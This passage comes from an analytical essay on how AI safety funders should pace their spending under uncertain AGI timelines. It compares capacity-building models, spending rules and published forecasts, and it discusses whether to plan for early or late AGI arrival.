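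The movement stops growing because departures rise in proportion to its size, while recruiting has steep diminishing returns that money can't overcome. In the discussion of *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, Sempere gives the example of a movement with unlimited money whose yearly recruits equal the natural logarithm of the number of recruiters. If everyone recruits and 5% leave each year, the movement settles at 90 members, with 4.5 people joining and 4.5 leaving annually. But if the number of recruits depends on the square root of recruiters times money, the movement can keep growing as long as its budget does. Sempere says evidence about real movements could reverse the conclusion.

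The long-run result has little bearing on a funder who is worried about AGI. In one of the 2020 draft's examples, spending on recruiting grows by 5.96% a year and spending on direct work by 5.94%, so the ratio between them takes a thousand years to change by about a fifth. Most AI safety funders probably don't count as patient either. With the draft's 6% return and 3% productivity growth, and η = 0.3, a funder counts as patient only if their discount rate is below 3.9% a year. That rate includes the hazard rate of AGI, so a funder who assumes a constant hazard rate and a median wait of less than 18 years is over the limit.

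The recruiting equation is more useful to such a funder because it makes growth depend on the people already in the field as well as on money. Even a large fund can't build a large field quickly if there are few people to teach newcomers.

One commenter objected that the model accounts for people leaving the movement but not for donors withdrawing their money. The reply was that such withdrawals amount to a lower return on capital, which makes a movement more likely to count as impatient.

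### Building capacity and using it up

Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model that includes a date for AGI. The funder has a stock of capacity, K, made up of money, people, skills, organisations and trust. Capacity grows if the funder leaves it invested, and the funder can use some of it up on direct work, C. Examples are applying safety techniques to current AI systems, or asking AI developers and policymakers for favours. The equations are

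K′ = r(t) × K − x

C′ = c(t) × x^0.3 − 0.5 × C,

where x is the capacity used up per year and c(t) again represents competition. Only direct work raises the chance of success, along an S-shaped curve. A large and skilled field that never applies its knowledge does nothing to make AGI safer.

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. If it slows at the same pace as capital growth in the main model, unused capacity becomes about 17 times as large in ten years. Direct work loses value at a continuous rate of 50% a year, which leaves 61% after one year and 37% after two. (Cook and Corlouer give 37% for one year, which seems to be a mistake.) If a funder used half of all capacity for a year and AGI arrived that year, the chance of success would be 50% in the easy case, 25% in the medium case and 10% in the hard case.

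For median arrival dates of 2040 and 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3% of capacity a year at the start. For a 2030 median, it uses 5% to 10%. Even at 10%, capacity would grow by 30% in the first year. These rates are far lower than the main model's 25% to 35% of capital for a 2030 median, mostly because training a researcher counts as spending in the main model but as part of capacity growth in the alternate model.

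Cook and Corlouer say that both models support spending faster than the community did in 2022. For the alternate model, this conclusion depends on how much capacity the community was already using up, which is much harder to estimate than its grants. They emphasize the main model more because a funder can act on its output more directly.

### Why the heaviest use comes after the most likely year

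In all of the alternate model's results, the heaviest use of capacity begins only after the most likely arrival date of AGI. A commenter on Cook and Corlouer's post called this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it was absurd enough to show that the model is wrong.

Much of the oddity comes from the log-normal distribution, whose most likely date is well before its median. The table shows this for the three timelines in the alternate model, calculated from Cook and Corlouer's dates.

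| Median date for AGI | Most likely date | Chance that AGI arrives before the most likely date | Fastest yearly fall in probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | around 2024 | 11% | 14% |
| 2040 | around 2027 | 13% | 6% |
| 2050 | around 2033 | 17% | 4% |

More than 80% of the probability falls after the most likely arrival date for AGI, so it would be strange for a funder to use capacity most heavily at that date and then cut back.

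The hazard-and-return rule explains the rest, with one change. Direct work lasts only a year or two here, so its value depends on the chance that AGI arrives soon after the funder pays for it. The funder should keep increasing direct work as long as capacity grows faster than this chance falls, after allowing for any discount rate. Suppose AGI has a 6% chance of arriving this year and a 5.5% chance of arriving next year, and a unit of capacity held back for a year becomes 1.2 units. That capacity is about 8% less likely to be useful next year, but there is 20% more of it, so waiting raises its expected benefit by 10%.

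In all three timelines, capacity always grows faster than the yearly probability of AGI falls, so by this rule alone, direct work would increase forever. In the full model, it levels off because of the S-shaped success curve and the plan's end date.

So the result follows from the assumptions and doesn't refute the model. But the commenter had reason to be suspicious, because the long-run growth rate of 20% can't be right. If capacity meant only people, and the field started with 1,000 of them in 2022, it would have 16 billion by 2100 if none of that capacity were used up. Ord expected growth to reach a plateau, and Sempere and Trammell's movement stops growing. If capacity were growing by only 3% a year, the modified rule would put the heaviest use for a 2040 median at around 2027, which is the most likely date for AGI to arrive. The commenter's intuition seems about right for a mature field,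 rather than for the young one the model describes.

### Building capacity until 2050

Dickens got a more extreme result when he replaced money with labour in his 2021 model. He assumed that the field had about 1% of the labour it would need, that capacity-building returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to put all labour into building capacity until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

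At 20% a year, a field grows a hundredfold in 25 years, so in about 2046 this one reaches the size it will probably need. Research done much earlier would have little chance of being enough. But under this plan, if AGI arrives before 2050, which has a 50% chance, nobody will have done any research. The original model's ten-year steps and the value it gives to leftover resources probably make the plan more extreme.

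Dickens thought it was a problem to treat labour like money, because a researcher who works this decade can usually work the next one too. He changed the program so that research labour carried over, minus 3% a year for people who retire or quit. The plan still began with three decades of capacity-building. About 30% of labour per decade then went to research from 2050 to 2080, after which nearly everyone went back to building capacity. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

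If the median wait for AGI is seven years, the same field would by then have reached less than 4% of the size it needs. It would probably be too small under any plan, so in this model a funder with short timelines has little reason to spend only on building capacity and not on research.

### Telling investment from spending

A funder can spend quickly and still be investing. Suppose a funder with $100 million gives away $25 million a year, about what the main model recommends if the safety problem is easy and the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2030. If $22 million of this pays for fellowships, new organisations and training for grantmakers, and $3 million pays for short-lived direct work, the fund shrinks, but the field's capacity may well grow. Some of these grants also prepare the funder to give more later.

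We can therefore tell little about whether a funder is being patient from its spending rate alone. Coefficient Giving's yearly totals, for instance, combine technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. A budget that separated building capacity from using it would be more informative, but many grants do both. A research grant can fund a paper that is out of date in two years while training a researcher who stays in the field for twenty. Visible results also attract people to the field, so commenters on Sempere and Trammell's model suggested adding a link from direct work to recruiting. Sempere agreed that this could raise the value of direct work.

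It is even harder to know how much of a field's growth comes from its funding. In the alternate model, all growth is a return on capacity the funder has left invested. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 people to 1,400 in a year. If 300 of the newcomers joined because AI was in the news, and only 100 because of the people and programmes already there, the return on existing capacity is 10%, not 40%. With a hazard rate of 10%, a 40% return would make a strong case for building capacity, but a 10% return leaves no clear case either way.

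If a training programme has more good applicants than places, a funder could estimate how many people it adds to the field by drawing lots among the borderline applicants. Three years later, the funder would check how many of those admitted and how many of those turned away work on AI safety. If the shares are 50% and 35%, the programme has added 15 people for every 100 places. This estimate omits anyone those 15 go on to recruit, and compounding growth depends on those later recruits. A funder who expects AGI in 2027 would also get the result too late to use it.

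## Does the answer depend on the median date or on the tails?

Most published spending schedules are labelled by a median date. Cook and Corlouer's nine main cases, for example, use 2030, 2040 and 2050. But a median leaves out most of a forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord uses Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, about four years away, but Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on such AI arriving within a year and another 10% on it taking more than 25 years. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" takes it to mean three to five.

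How much this matters for a budget depends on the funder's spending rule. Dickens's 2026 rule is sensitive to the early tail, and the hazard-and-return rule is sensitive to the late tail.

### The early tail

Under Dickens's rule, with its separate pot for each possible arrival year, giving starts at the average of 1/T, where T is the number of years until AGI. For a log-normal distribution with median m and spread σ, this is

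starting rate = e^(σ²/2) / m.

About 68% of the probability lies between m/e^σ and m × e^σ. The median, m, is seven years throughout the table. The last column is for a different rule, explained below.

| Spread, σ | 68% range for the wait | Chance of AGI within two years | Average of 1/T | 1 / average of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.7 to 10.4 years | 0.1% | 15% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 to 15.6 years | 6% | 20% | 10% |
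| 1.2 | 2.1 to 23 years | 15% | 29% | 7% |

Under Dickens's rule, a funder who switches from the narrowest of these forecasts to the widest should start giving almost twice as fast, even though the median is the same. The whole increase comes from the early half of the distribution. As σ rises from 0.4 to 1.2, the contribution of dates before the median rises from 10 to 26 percentage points of the starting rate, while that of dates after the median falls from 5 to 3. The later dates can never contribute more than about 7 points, because a 50% chance of waiting at least seven years adds at most 0.5/7 to the rate.

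These are continuous rates. A donor who gives once a year, and who treats AGI that arrives in the first few weeks as if it took the full year to arrive, would start by spending 14%, 17% or 21%.

Dickens also tried a Pareto distribution with the same median and a minimum wait of three years. Under this distribution, AGI has an 8% chance of taking more than 70 years, compared with 0.2% under the log-normal with σ = 0.8. But his first gift is around 20% in both cases, because the chance of waiting more than 70 years adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the gift.

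The two schedules do differ later. Dickens found that the Pareto schedule spends more at the beginning and drops quickly, while the log-normal one is more spread out. Under the Pareto distribution, no pot can run out in the first three years. AGI then has a 21% chance of arriving in the fourth year, so a large part of the fund is budgeted to last no more than four years.

His figure for the Pareto distribution may be too high. With exactly this minimum and median, the average of 1/T is 15%. Using the probability density at each whole year from year three onward as that year's probability gives 20%, but those probabilities add up to 115%.

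A more serious problem is that, if AGI could arrive any day, the rule's starting pace depends on how often the donor gives. With a constant hazard rate and a median of seven years, a donor who gives once a year starts by giving 25% of the fund. A donor who gives monthly starts by giving 4% in the first month, a pace of 48% a year. Shorter intervals raise the starting pace without limit, because the average of 1/T is infinite. The choice of interval can therefore matter as much as the median.

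### The late tail

Under the hazard-and-return rule, the best schedule is the one with the most expected progress. The effect of the late tail is easiest to see when returns to spending are logarithmic. The investment return then doesn't affect the schedule, and the amount of today's money set aside for year t is proportional to S(t), the chance that AGI has not arrived by then. Adding up S(t) over all years gives the average of T, the wait until AGI. The best starting rate is 1 divided by this average, so it depends on the late tail.

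For a log-normal distribution, this is e^(−σ²/2) / m, whereas Dickens's formula gives e^(σ²/2) / m. If the funder were certain that AGI would take seven years, both rules would start at 1/7, or 14%. Uncertainty multiplies Dickens's rate by e^(σ²/2) and divides the other rate by the same factor. With a median of seven years and σ = 1.2, Dickens's rule starts at 29% and the other at 7%.

If T is the number of years until AGI, a 10% chance of AGI in one year adds 10 percentage points to the average of 1/T and 0.1 years to the average wait, while a 10% chance of AGI in 100 years adds 0.1 percentage points and ten years.

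The rules disagree because they treat distant dates differently. Under Dickens's rule, the funder immediately starts spending even the money allotted to AGI arriving in year 100. A funder who maximises expected progress holds some money back in case AGI arrives late, because a long wait leaves many years in which that money could still buy useful research. If the money earns a return, this reserve grows, and the late tail matters even more.

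### Two possible worlds

Suppose a funder gives equal odds to a fast world with a hazard rate of 20% a year and a slow world with a hazard rate of 2%. The median wait is nine years, the same as for a constant hazard rate of 7.7%. The table compares these two forecasts and two variations. Its last two columns assume η = 0.3 and a 5% return.

| Hazard rate | Median wait | Dickens's 2026 rule, first year | Hazard-and-return rule, starting rate | Same, with a 2% discount rate |
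|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% for certain | 9.0 years | 21% | 9% | 12% |
| 20% or 2% | 9.0 years | 23% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 20% or 2.9% | 7.9 years | 24% | 4.6% | 12% |
| 40% or 2% | 5.6 years | 31% | 1.9% | 13% |

Without a discount rate, the median is almost useless for predicting the spending rate that the hazard-and-return rule gives. The first two forecasts have the same median, but the spending rate is five times as high under one as under the other. Doubling the hazard rate in the fast world brings the median forward by more than three years but barely changes the spending rate. Raising the hazard rate in the slow world from 2% to 2.9% brings the median forward by only about one year but multiplies the spending rate by 2.5.

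Dickens's rule does the opposite. It barely changes when the slow world changes, but if AGI arrives sooner in the fast world, the first gift rises from 23% to 31%.

A starting rate of 1.8% is hard to take seriously as advice, because the plan behind it reserves 46% of today's capital for spending more than a century from now, when there is only a 7% chance that AGI will take that long. The reserve is this large because the model assumes that the fund can grow at 5% forever and that more progress always helps. If the plan stops at 2100, the starting rate rises to about 4%. An S-shaped payoff would also shrink the reserve.

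Still, a funder who accepts the simple model can lose a lot by looking only at the median. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, a funder who assumes a constant 7.7% and spends 9% of capital every year gets 47% less expected progress than the best plan would produce.

### Why a small discount rate matters so much

With a 2% discount rate, the four forecasts give starting rates between 10% and 13%. The discount applies to the date AGI arrives, as in Cook and Corlouer's model. It halves the average value of success in the slow world, where AGI takes 50 years on average, but lowers it by only 9% in the fast one. A funder who plans from the median alone then loses 7% of the achievable progress instead of 47%.

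The result depends on whether the discount rate is above or below η × r, which is 1.5% here. If it is above, delaying the whole plan eventually stops being worthwhile, however slowly the hazard rate falls. If it is below, a sufficiently heavy late tail can still lower the spending rate towards zero. Cook's 90% interval for the discount rate, 0.5% to 5%, includes both cases. At a discount rate of 0.5%, the mix of 20% and 2% hazard rates gives a starting spending rate of 4%, compared with 10% for the constant hazard rate.

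Whether the late tail matters therefore depends partly on the risk of other catastrophes. A funder can get a reasonable spending rate from the median if there is a real chance each year that another catastrophe will make AI safety work useless, but one who thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely has to form a view about what the world will look like if AGI takes 50 or 100 years.

### Log-normals that start at zero

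The numerical models are weak in the early tail, because most log-normal distributions give AGI very little chance of arriving in the next year or two. Cook and Corlouer's shortest timeline, with a median of 2030, implied about a 0.1% chance of AGI within a year of 2022. A constant hazard rate with the same median would have implied 8%.

They note that giving some probability to AGI arriving in the next few years would inevitably call for higher spending at the start, and they expect the later part of the schedule to stay much the same. They are describing their alternate model, but the same thing happens in the simpler rules.

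Suppose the log-normal with a median of seven years and σ = 0.8 is changed to include an extra 10% chance of AGI, spread evenly over the next two years, with the original distribution scaled down to make room. The median moves from 7.0 to 6.3 years. The first yearly gift in Dickens's model rises from 17% to 23%, and the starting rate under the hazard-and-return rule with a 2% discount rate rises from 14% to about 16%. A funder who wouldn't be very surprised by AGI next year should add that probability by hand, because a curve fitted through two later dates may leave it out.

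### What are accurate timelines worth?

Another way to judge how much the forecast matters is to measure how much worse a spending schedule does when it is planned for the wrong one. Cook (2022) did this with two complete distributions, a short timeline with a median of 2027 and the Metaculus forecast with a median of 2039, so both the median and the tails changed.

The funder assigns a probability to each timeline and computes the best spending schedule for the resulting mixture. After more thought, the funder revises those probabilities. Cook computes the best schedule for the revised probabilities and uses them to evaluate both the old and new schedules. The difference in value between the two schedules is the gain from changing the plan.

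For a problem of medium difficulty, his summary gives gains of 40% for switching to the earlier timeline and 20% for switching to the later one. His detailed results differ slightly, with gains of 35% and 20% in the main model and 45% and 18% in the alternate model.

In his discussion of the results, Cook writes that being very confident in short timelines leaves more room for improvement than being very confident in later ones. In his summary, the opposite holds for a problem of medium difficulty. The claim in the discussion may be true mainly for hard problems.

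The gains are smallest in the easy case, probably because the funder does fairly well under any plan. Cook thinks timelines matter more in the alternate model partly because capacity grows faster than money, so using up capacity too early is a worse mistake.

Small changes in the odds are worth almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the timelines gains very little. We would expect this near the top of a smooth curve, where the loss from a slightly wrong plan grows roughly with the square of the error. If an error of 100 percentage points causes a 40% loss, an error of 10 points would cause a loss of about 0.4%.

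Cook's figures for the mixtures show which parts of the forecast move as a funder becomes less sure.

| Confidence in the short timeline | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

When confidence in the short timeline falls from 100% to 50%, the lower quartile moves by one year, the median by three and the upper quartile by eleven. A funder who was convinced that AGI is near and begins to doubt it has therefore mostly revised their view of the late tail. Under the hazard-and-return rule, that can be a reason to spend considerably more slowly. Under Dickens's rule, the starting rate is the weighted average of the rates for the two timelines, about 26% and 11%, so changing the probability of the short timeline by ten percentage points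 changes the starting rate by 1.5 percentage points.

Cook also asked whether it is worth giving up working time to improve a forecast. In a rough model in his appendix, pausing work to think about timelines is worthwhile if the better plan raises a person's output enough over the years left before AGI. Someone who learns that AGI is further away than they thought has more years to make up the lost time. Cook calls the model "highly flawed", and it seems more useful for deciding who should do this thinking than how long they should spend on it. The best candidates are people with strong but fragile opinions, since they have the most to gain from reconsidering.

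In 2022, Cook thought the field was spending too little under either timeline, so a funder could support more spending without deciding which timeline was right. That argument is weaker now that spending has grown so much.

### Three forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date for AGI of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

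The 2050 median leaves out the other 20% of experts. If their doubts mean that they expect AGI after 2100, the overall median is about 2056. If they expect AGI never to arrive, the best schedule doesn't change, because safety research would then have no use whenever the funder paid for it.

Ord's own forecast in the Forethought essay has a much wider range. His median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that everyone should have a broad distribution, because well-informed people still disagree and many of them are very unsure themselves.

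The third forecast in the table is the February figure from Metaculus, as reported by 80,000 Hours. Metaculus also lists a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, but the table uses the February figure because it comes with a lower quartile. The calculations for Ord and the panel use a log-normal with a different spread on each side of the median, so that it passes through all three dates. The last two columns assume η = 0.3, a 5% return and a 2% discount rate.

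| Forecast | Early date | Median | Late date | Dickens's 2026 rule, first year | Hazard-and-return rule | Constant hazard with the same median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February | 25% by 2029 | 2033 | 75% by 2042 (from the fit) | 22% | 14% | 15% |
| Ord | 10% by 2029 | 2038 | 90% by 2126 | 12% | 8% | 9% |
| Expert panel | 25% by 2039 | 2050 | 75% by 2065 | 6% | 4% | 5% |

With this discount rate, the median alone gives the hazard-and-return rate to within about one percentage point. Even Ord's century-long tail lowers it only from 9% to 8%. The choice of forecaster and the choice of rule both matter much more than the shape of any one forecast. Dickens's first gift, for example, is about one and a half times as large as the hazard-and-return one in every row.

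Without a discount rate, Ord's forecast yields no optimal spending rate. It leaves a 14% chance of AGI after 2100, with a hazard rate that keeps falling, so waiting always looks better. If the funder ignores everything after 2100, the optimal rate is 6%. The panel's forecast, which is conditional on AGI before 2100, gives 3%.

The panel's dates may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. One of the panel's own forecasts shows the same tendency. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in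 May. But underestimating progress over the next year or two doesn't establish that the 2050 median is wrong, because the panel's AGI has to do far more than write software.

Forecasts of early arrival also need an adjustment. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published before its November forecast, predicts when AI milestones will arrive if development goes as fast as technically feasible. A funder has to add the chance that governments or companies slow development, and assign most of that probability to later arrival dates.

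One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also thought his own model's forecasts were too confident. It gave a 70% chance by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035, that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. If we fit a log-normal distribution to each pair of figures, the change moves the median only about six months later but doubles the chance of waiting past 2035, from about 10% to 20%. Doubts about a model often increase the probability of late dates more than they shift the median, so someone who reads only the median date won't notice them.

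### After a year without AGI

What a year without AGI implies for the spending rate depends on the shape of the forecast.

Suppose five years pass and nothing else changes. A funder who started with the narrow log-normal (median seven years, σ = 0.4) now has a median wait of about 2.7 more years. With a constant hazard, the median wait is unchanged. With Ord's forecast, it grows from 12 years to nearly 14. Dickens calls a distribution like Ord's fat-tailed.

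In the example with two worlds, each year without AGI is evidence against the fast world. The chance of being in the fast world falls from 50% to 29% after five years and to 14% after ten. With a 2% discount rate, the best spending rate falls from 10% to 7% after five years and to 5% after ten.

A complete schedule already includes these changes, but a single rate does not, so a funder who has only the rate needs to recalculate it every year. In this example, spending 10% a year is right at first but twice the right rate by year ten. Another mistake is to keep the original median date until it arrives and then postpone it by a few years. This treats a long-tailed forecast as a narrow one and makes the spending rate too high.

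News has recently moved forecasts much more than the passing of time has. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts again, mainly because of the AI evaluation group METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

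A schedule set in the summer couldn't have allowed for this, and a funder who accepts the new forecast has good reason to replace that schedule immediately. Most news changes the odds much less and can wait for the next yearly budget.

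## Should a funder plan mainly for early or late arrival?

A spending plan should weight each possible AGI arrival date by its probability times its leverage, which is the good that a unit of effort would do if AGI arrived on that date. A timeline distribution gives only the probabilities, so a funder also needs to estimate leverage.

Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years and a 75% chance of arriving in fifteen. A funder can pay for emergency measures that help only if it arrives early, or for a research programme that helps only if it arrives late. The first $10 million spent on emergency measures lowers the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points if AGI comes early, and the first $10 million spent on research lowers it by 0.1 points if AGI comes late. After weighting by the probability of each scenario, the expected reductions are 0.1 points for the emergency measures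 and 0.075 for the research. With η = 0.3, the best plan puts 60% of the money into the early scenario, even though it is a third as likely as the late one. If the first $10 million were equally effective in both scenarios, the early one would get 17%.

### Fewer people working on the early case

Extra safety work can achieve more if AGI arrives early, because less work will have been done by then. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work aimed at AGI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AGI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total resources it ever receives. An extra unit of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the resources.

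He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late, and that the late problem would get ten times the resources of the early one. The product, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, is 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. But estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, which would give a product between 0.5 and 10 even with the other two medians held fixed.

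The comparison also depends on the assumed returns. If the chance of success rose with total resources to the power 0.3, the factor of ten would shrink to five, and the early problem would be worth only 1.7 times as much as the late one. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost to a field today is still a 1% boost decades later. In that model, the late problem was worth about 50% more than the early one.

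In 2015, early arrival meant AGI before 2035, which Metaculus forecasters now think is more likely than not. The probabilities in this calculation are therefore out of date, but the argument about neglected scenarios still applies.

### What success is worth at different dates

In the Forethought note on leverage, published in January 2026, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They distinguish two ways a funder can do good. One is to lower the risk that AI takes over, which is worth the reduction in risk times the value of the future without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for instance by preventing coups that use AI, and this is worth the improvement times the chance of avoiding a takeover.

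The usual argument for planning around early arrival is based only on the reduction in risk. MacAskill and Taylor accept that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of takeover. But the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and at that rate it would have two to six times its current resources after eight years. Later arrival also leaves more time to learn which work is useful. However, governments and other donors would also have had longer to act, so the best opportunities may be gone.

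They then estimate how good the future would be without a takeover. Each row of the table is conditional on the rows above it, and the last row is the product of the others.

| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
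| No failure to reflect or to cooperate | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

Both of them rate 2035 highest. AI progress would probably be slower then than in the 2027 scenario, which gives institutions time to respond, and by 2045 they think China is much more likely to lead. (The note gives Taylor's last figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16.)

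By these numbers, a funder has more leverage over takeover risk if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 only when the same effort lowers the risk by at least 30% to 50% more in the earlier case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policy staff who can start at once may well meet that condition. They doubt that funders meet it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before projects and staff exist. They advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035, and people who want to improve the future in other ways to plan for even later dates.

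The estimates support this only weakly. MacAskill and Taylor name concentration of power as the main problem with early dates, but the first row accounts for only 5% to 8% of extra value in 2035. Most of the gap comes from the third and fourth rows. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill has particularly little confidence in his for the fourth. They write that on a different day they might have rated the earliest date highest.

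The advice to funders rests more on how fast the field can absorb money, and that argument is stronger now that the end of 2027 is only a year away. A high enough probability of early arrival can still outweigh it. A funder who puts a 50% chance on arrival in 2027 and a 25% chance on arrival around 2035 should give more weight to 2027 as long as leverage in that case is more than half of what it would be in the 2035 case.

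### A portfolio for a broad forecast

In *Broad Timelines* (Effective Altruism Forum, March), Ord considers what to do if nobody can narrow down the forecast. He recommends a portfolio that leans towards early arrival by more than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities do too little to hedge against early arrival, but people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than hedging.

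Ord argues for work that assumes late arrival, partly because waiting years for results reduces its expected value only a little. A book takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, which reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. When the option that someone would otherwise think best takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. New organisations and research fields can also grow for years. For example, Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations, has more than 10,000 members.

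The 80% figure depends on Ord's own forecast. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, which has a median of four years, the same book keeps less than half its value. Ord also warns that plans fitted to today's companies, politicians and technology may be useless in 2035. A funder planning for late arrival can still spend money this year, for example on a new field that will matter in 2040.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He argued that early scenarios are riskier, more neglected and easier to plan for, because less will have changed. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if it comes early. He took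 most seriously MacAskill and Taylor's counterargument that much of the work should go into improving the future beyond preventing disaster, and that this work may have more leverage if AGI comes late, but he wasn't persuaded by it.

He was writing mainly about people's work, so he, MacAskill and Taylor disagree less than their titles and comments suggest. A researcher can change projects within a month, but a funder with a billion dollars needs to find projects that can use it.

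Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, quantified Greenblatt's position. Levin, who works at Coefficient Giving, started from when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which can be before or after any technical milestone. He multiplied Greenblatt's rough shares for four periods by leverage of 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after that. The last column changes only the pre-2029 multiplier, from 3 to 1.

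| Period | Share of important decisions | With Levin's leverage | With leverage of 1 before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 20% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 34% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 27% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 18% |

Levin adapted the multipliers from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. He applied them to career choices. In his example, a two-year master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective is worth taking without the leverage adjustment but not with it. The last column may be more accurate for money, since a funder can't scale up as quickly as a skilled person can start work.

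### One success curve, two opposite bets

Greenblatt's claim that riskier scenarios have more leverage holds only up to a point. On the S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer use for the chance of success, Q, an extra unit of preparedness adds

l × Q × (1 − Q),

which is largest at Q = 50%. If early arrival means a 50% chance of success and late arrival a 95% chance, extra preparedness does about five times as much good in the early case. If the chances are 10% and 50%, it does almost three times as much good in the late case.

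Delaney's *What timelines to act on* includes two arguments that fit the two ends of this curve. People who think disaster is unlikely overall should expect most disasters to follow an early arrival, so they should work on early scenarios. People who think disaster is very likely should work on late scenarios, where success is still possible. Delaney leans towards planning for early arrival and suggests using the 30th percentile of the timeline distribution. In Metaculus's February forecast, that is about late 2029 instead of 2033.

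Cook and Corlouer found cases of both bets in their model, on early arrival and on late arrival. In the first case, the funder saves for a late arrival even though the median date is 2030. They set today's chance of success at 0.1% and assume it rises quickly only after a lot of preparation. A gain of 30 units of preparedness raises the chance to only about 2%, but a gain of 70 units raises it to 52%. Where the chance rises fastest, one unit adds 250 times as much to it as a unit does today.

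Suppose a funder could gain 30 units by spending everything before 2030, or 70 units by 2040 if it saved first. Spending early gives at most a 2% chance of success. Saving almost always fails if AGI arrives before 2040, but under this timeline there is a 12% chance that AGI arrives later, in which case saving has a 52% chance of success. That gives saving about a 6% chance overall, so it is the better plan even though the money will most likely come too late.

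This bet also needs a low discount rate. Cook and Corlouer used 0.5% a year, at which a success 26 years away keeps 88% of its value, compared with 59% at their usual 2%. Influence must also either stay affordable or matter little, because the funder will buy it late. In their model, this kind of saving was only occasionally the best strategy.

The second bet is to spend quickly despite a median date of 2050, because influence soon fades or becomes expensive and research can't easily replace it. A very high discount rate would also favor spending quickly. In their example, preparedness is roughly R^0.6 × I^0.4, where R is research and I is influence. A funder left with a tenth of the influence loses 60% of its preparedness. To make up for that, it would need 4.6 times as much research, which at η = 0.3 would cost about 170 times as much over the same number of years.

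If AGI arrives late, this funder will probably be on the flat lower part of the curve whatever it does now, but it can reach the steep part if AGI arrives within a few years. The 9% chance of AGI by 2030 can then matter more to the plan than the much larger chance of a late arrival. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research into betting on early arrival because that bet can only be made now. A funder who can't reach the steep part at any date this century has no reason to bet on either early or late arrival, and should spend at a steadier rate.

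### Adding leverage to a schedule model

Their model therefore already includes one kind of leverage, the steepness of the curve at the preparedness the funder will have reached. It treats success as equally valuable at every date, apart from a constant discount rate. To include MacAskill and Taylor's argument, a modeller would add a value V(t) for a good outcome in year t:

U = Σ p(t) × V(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt).

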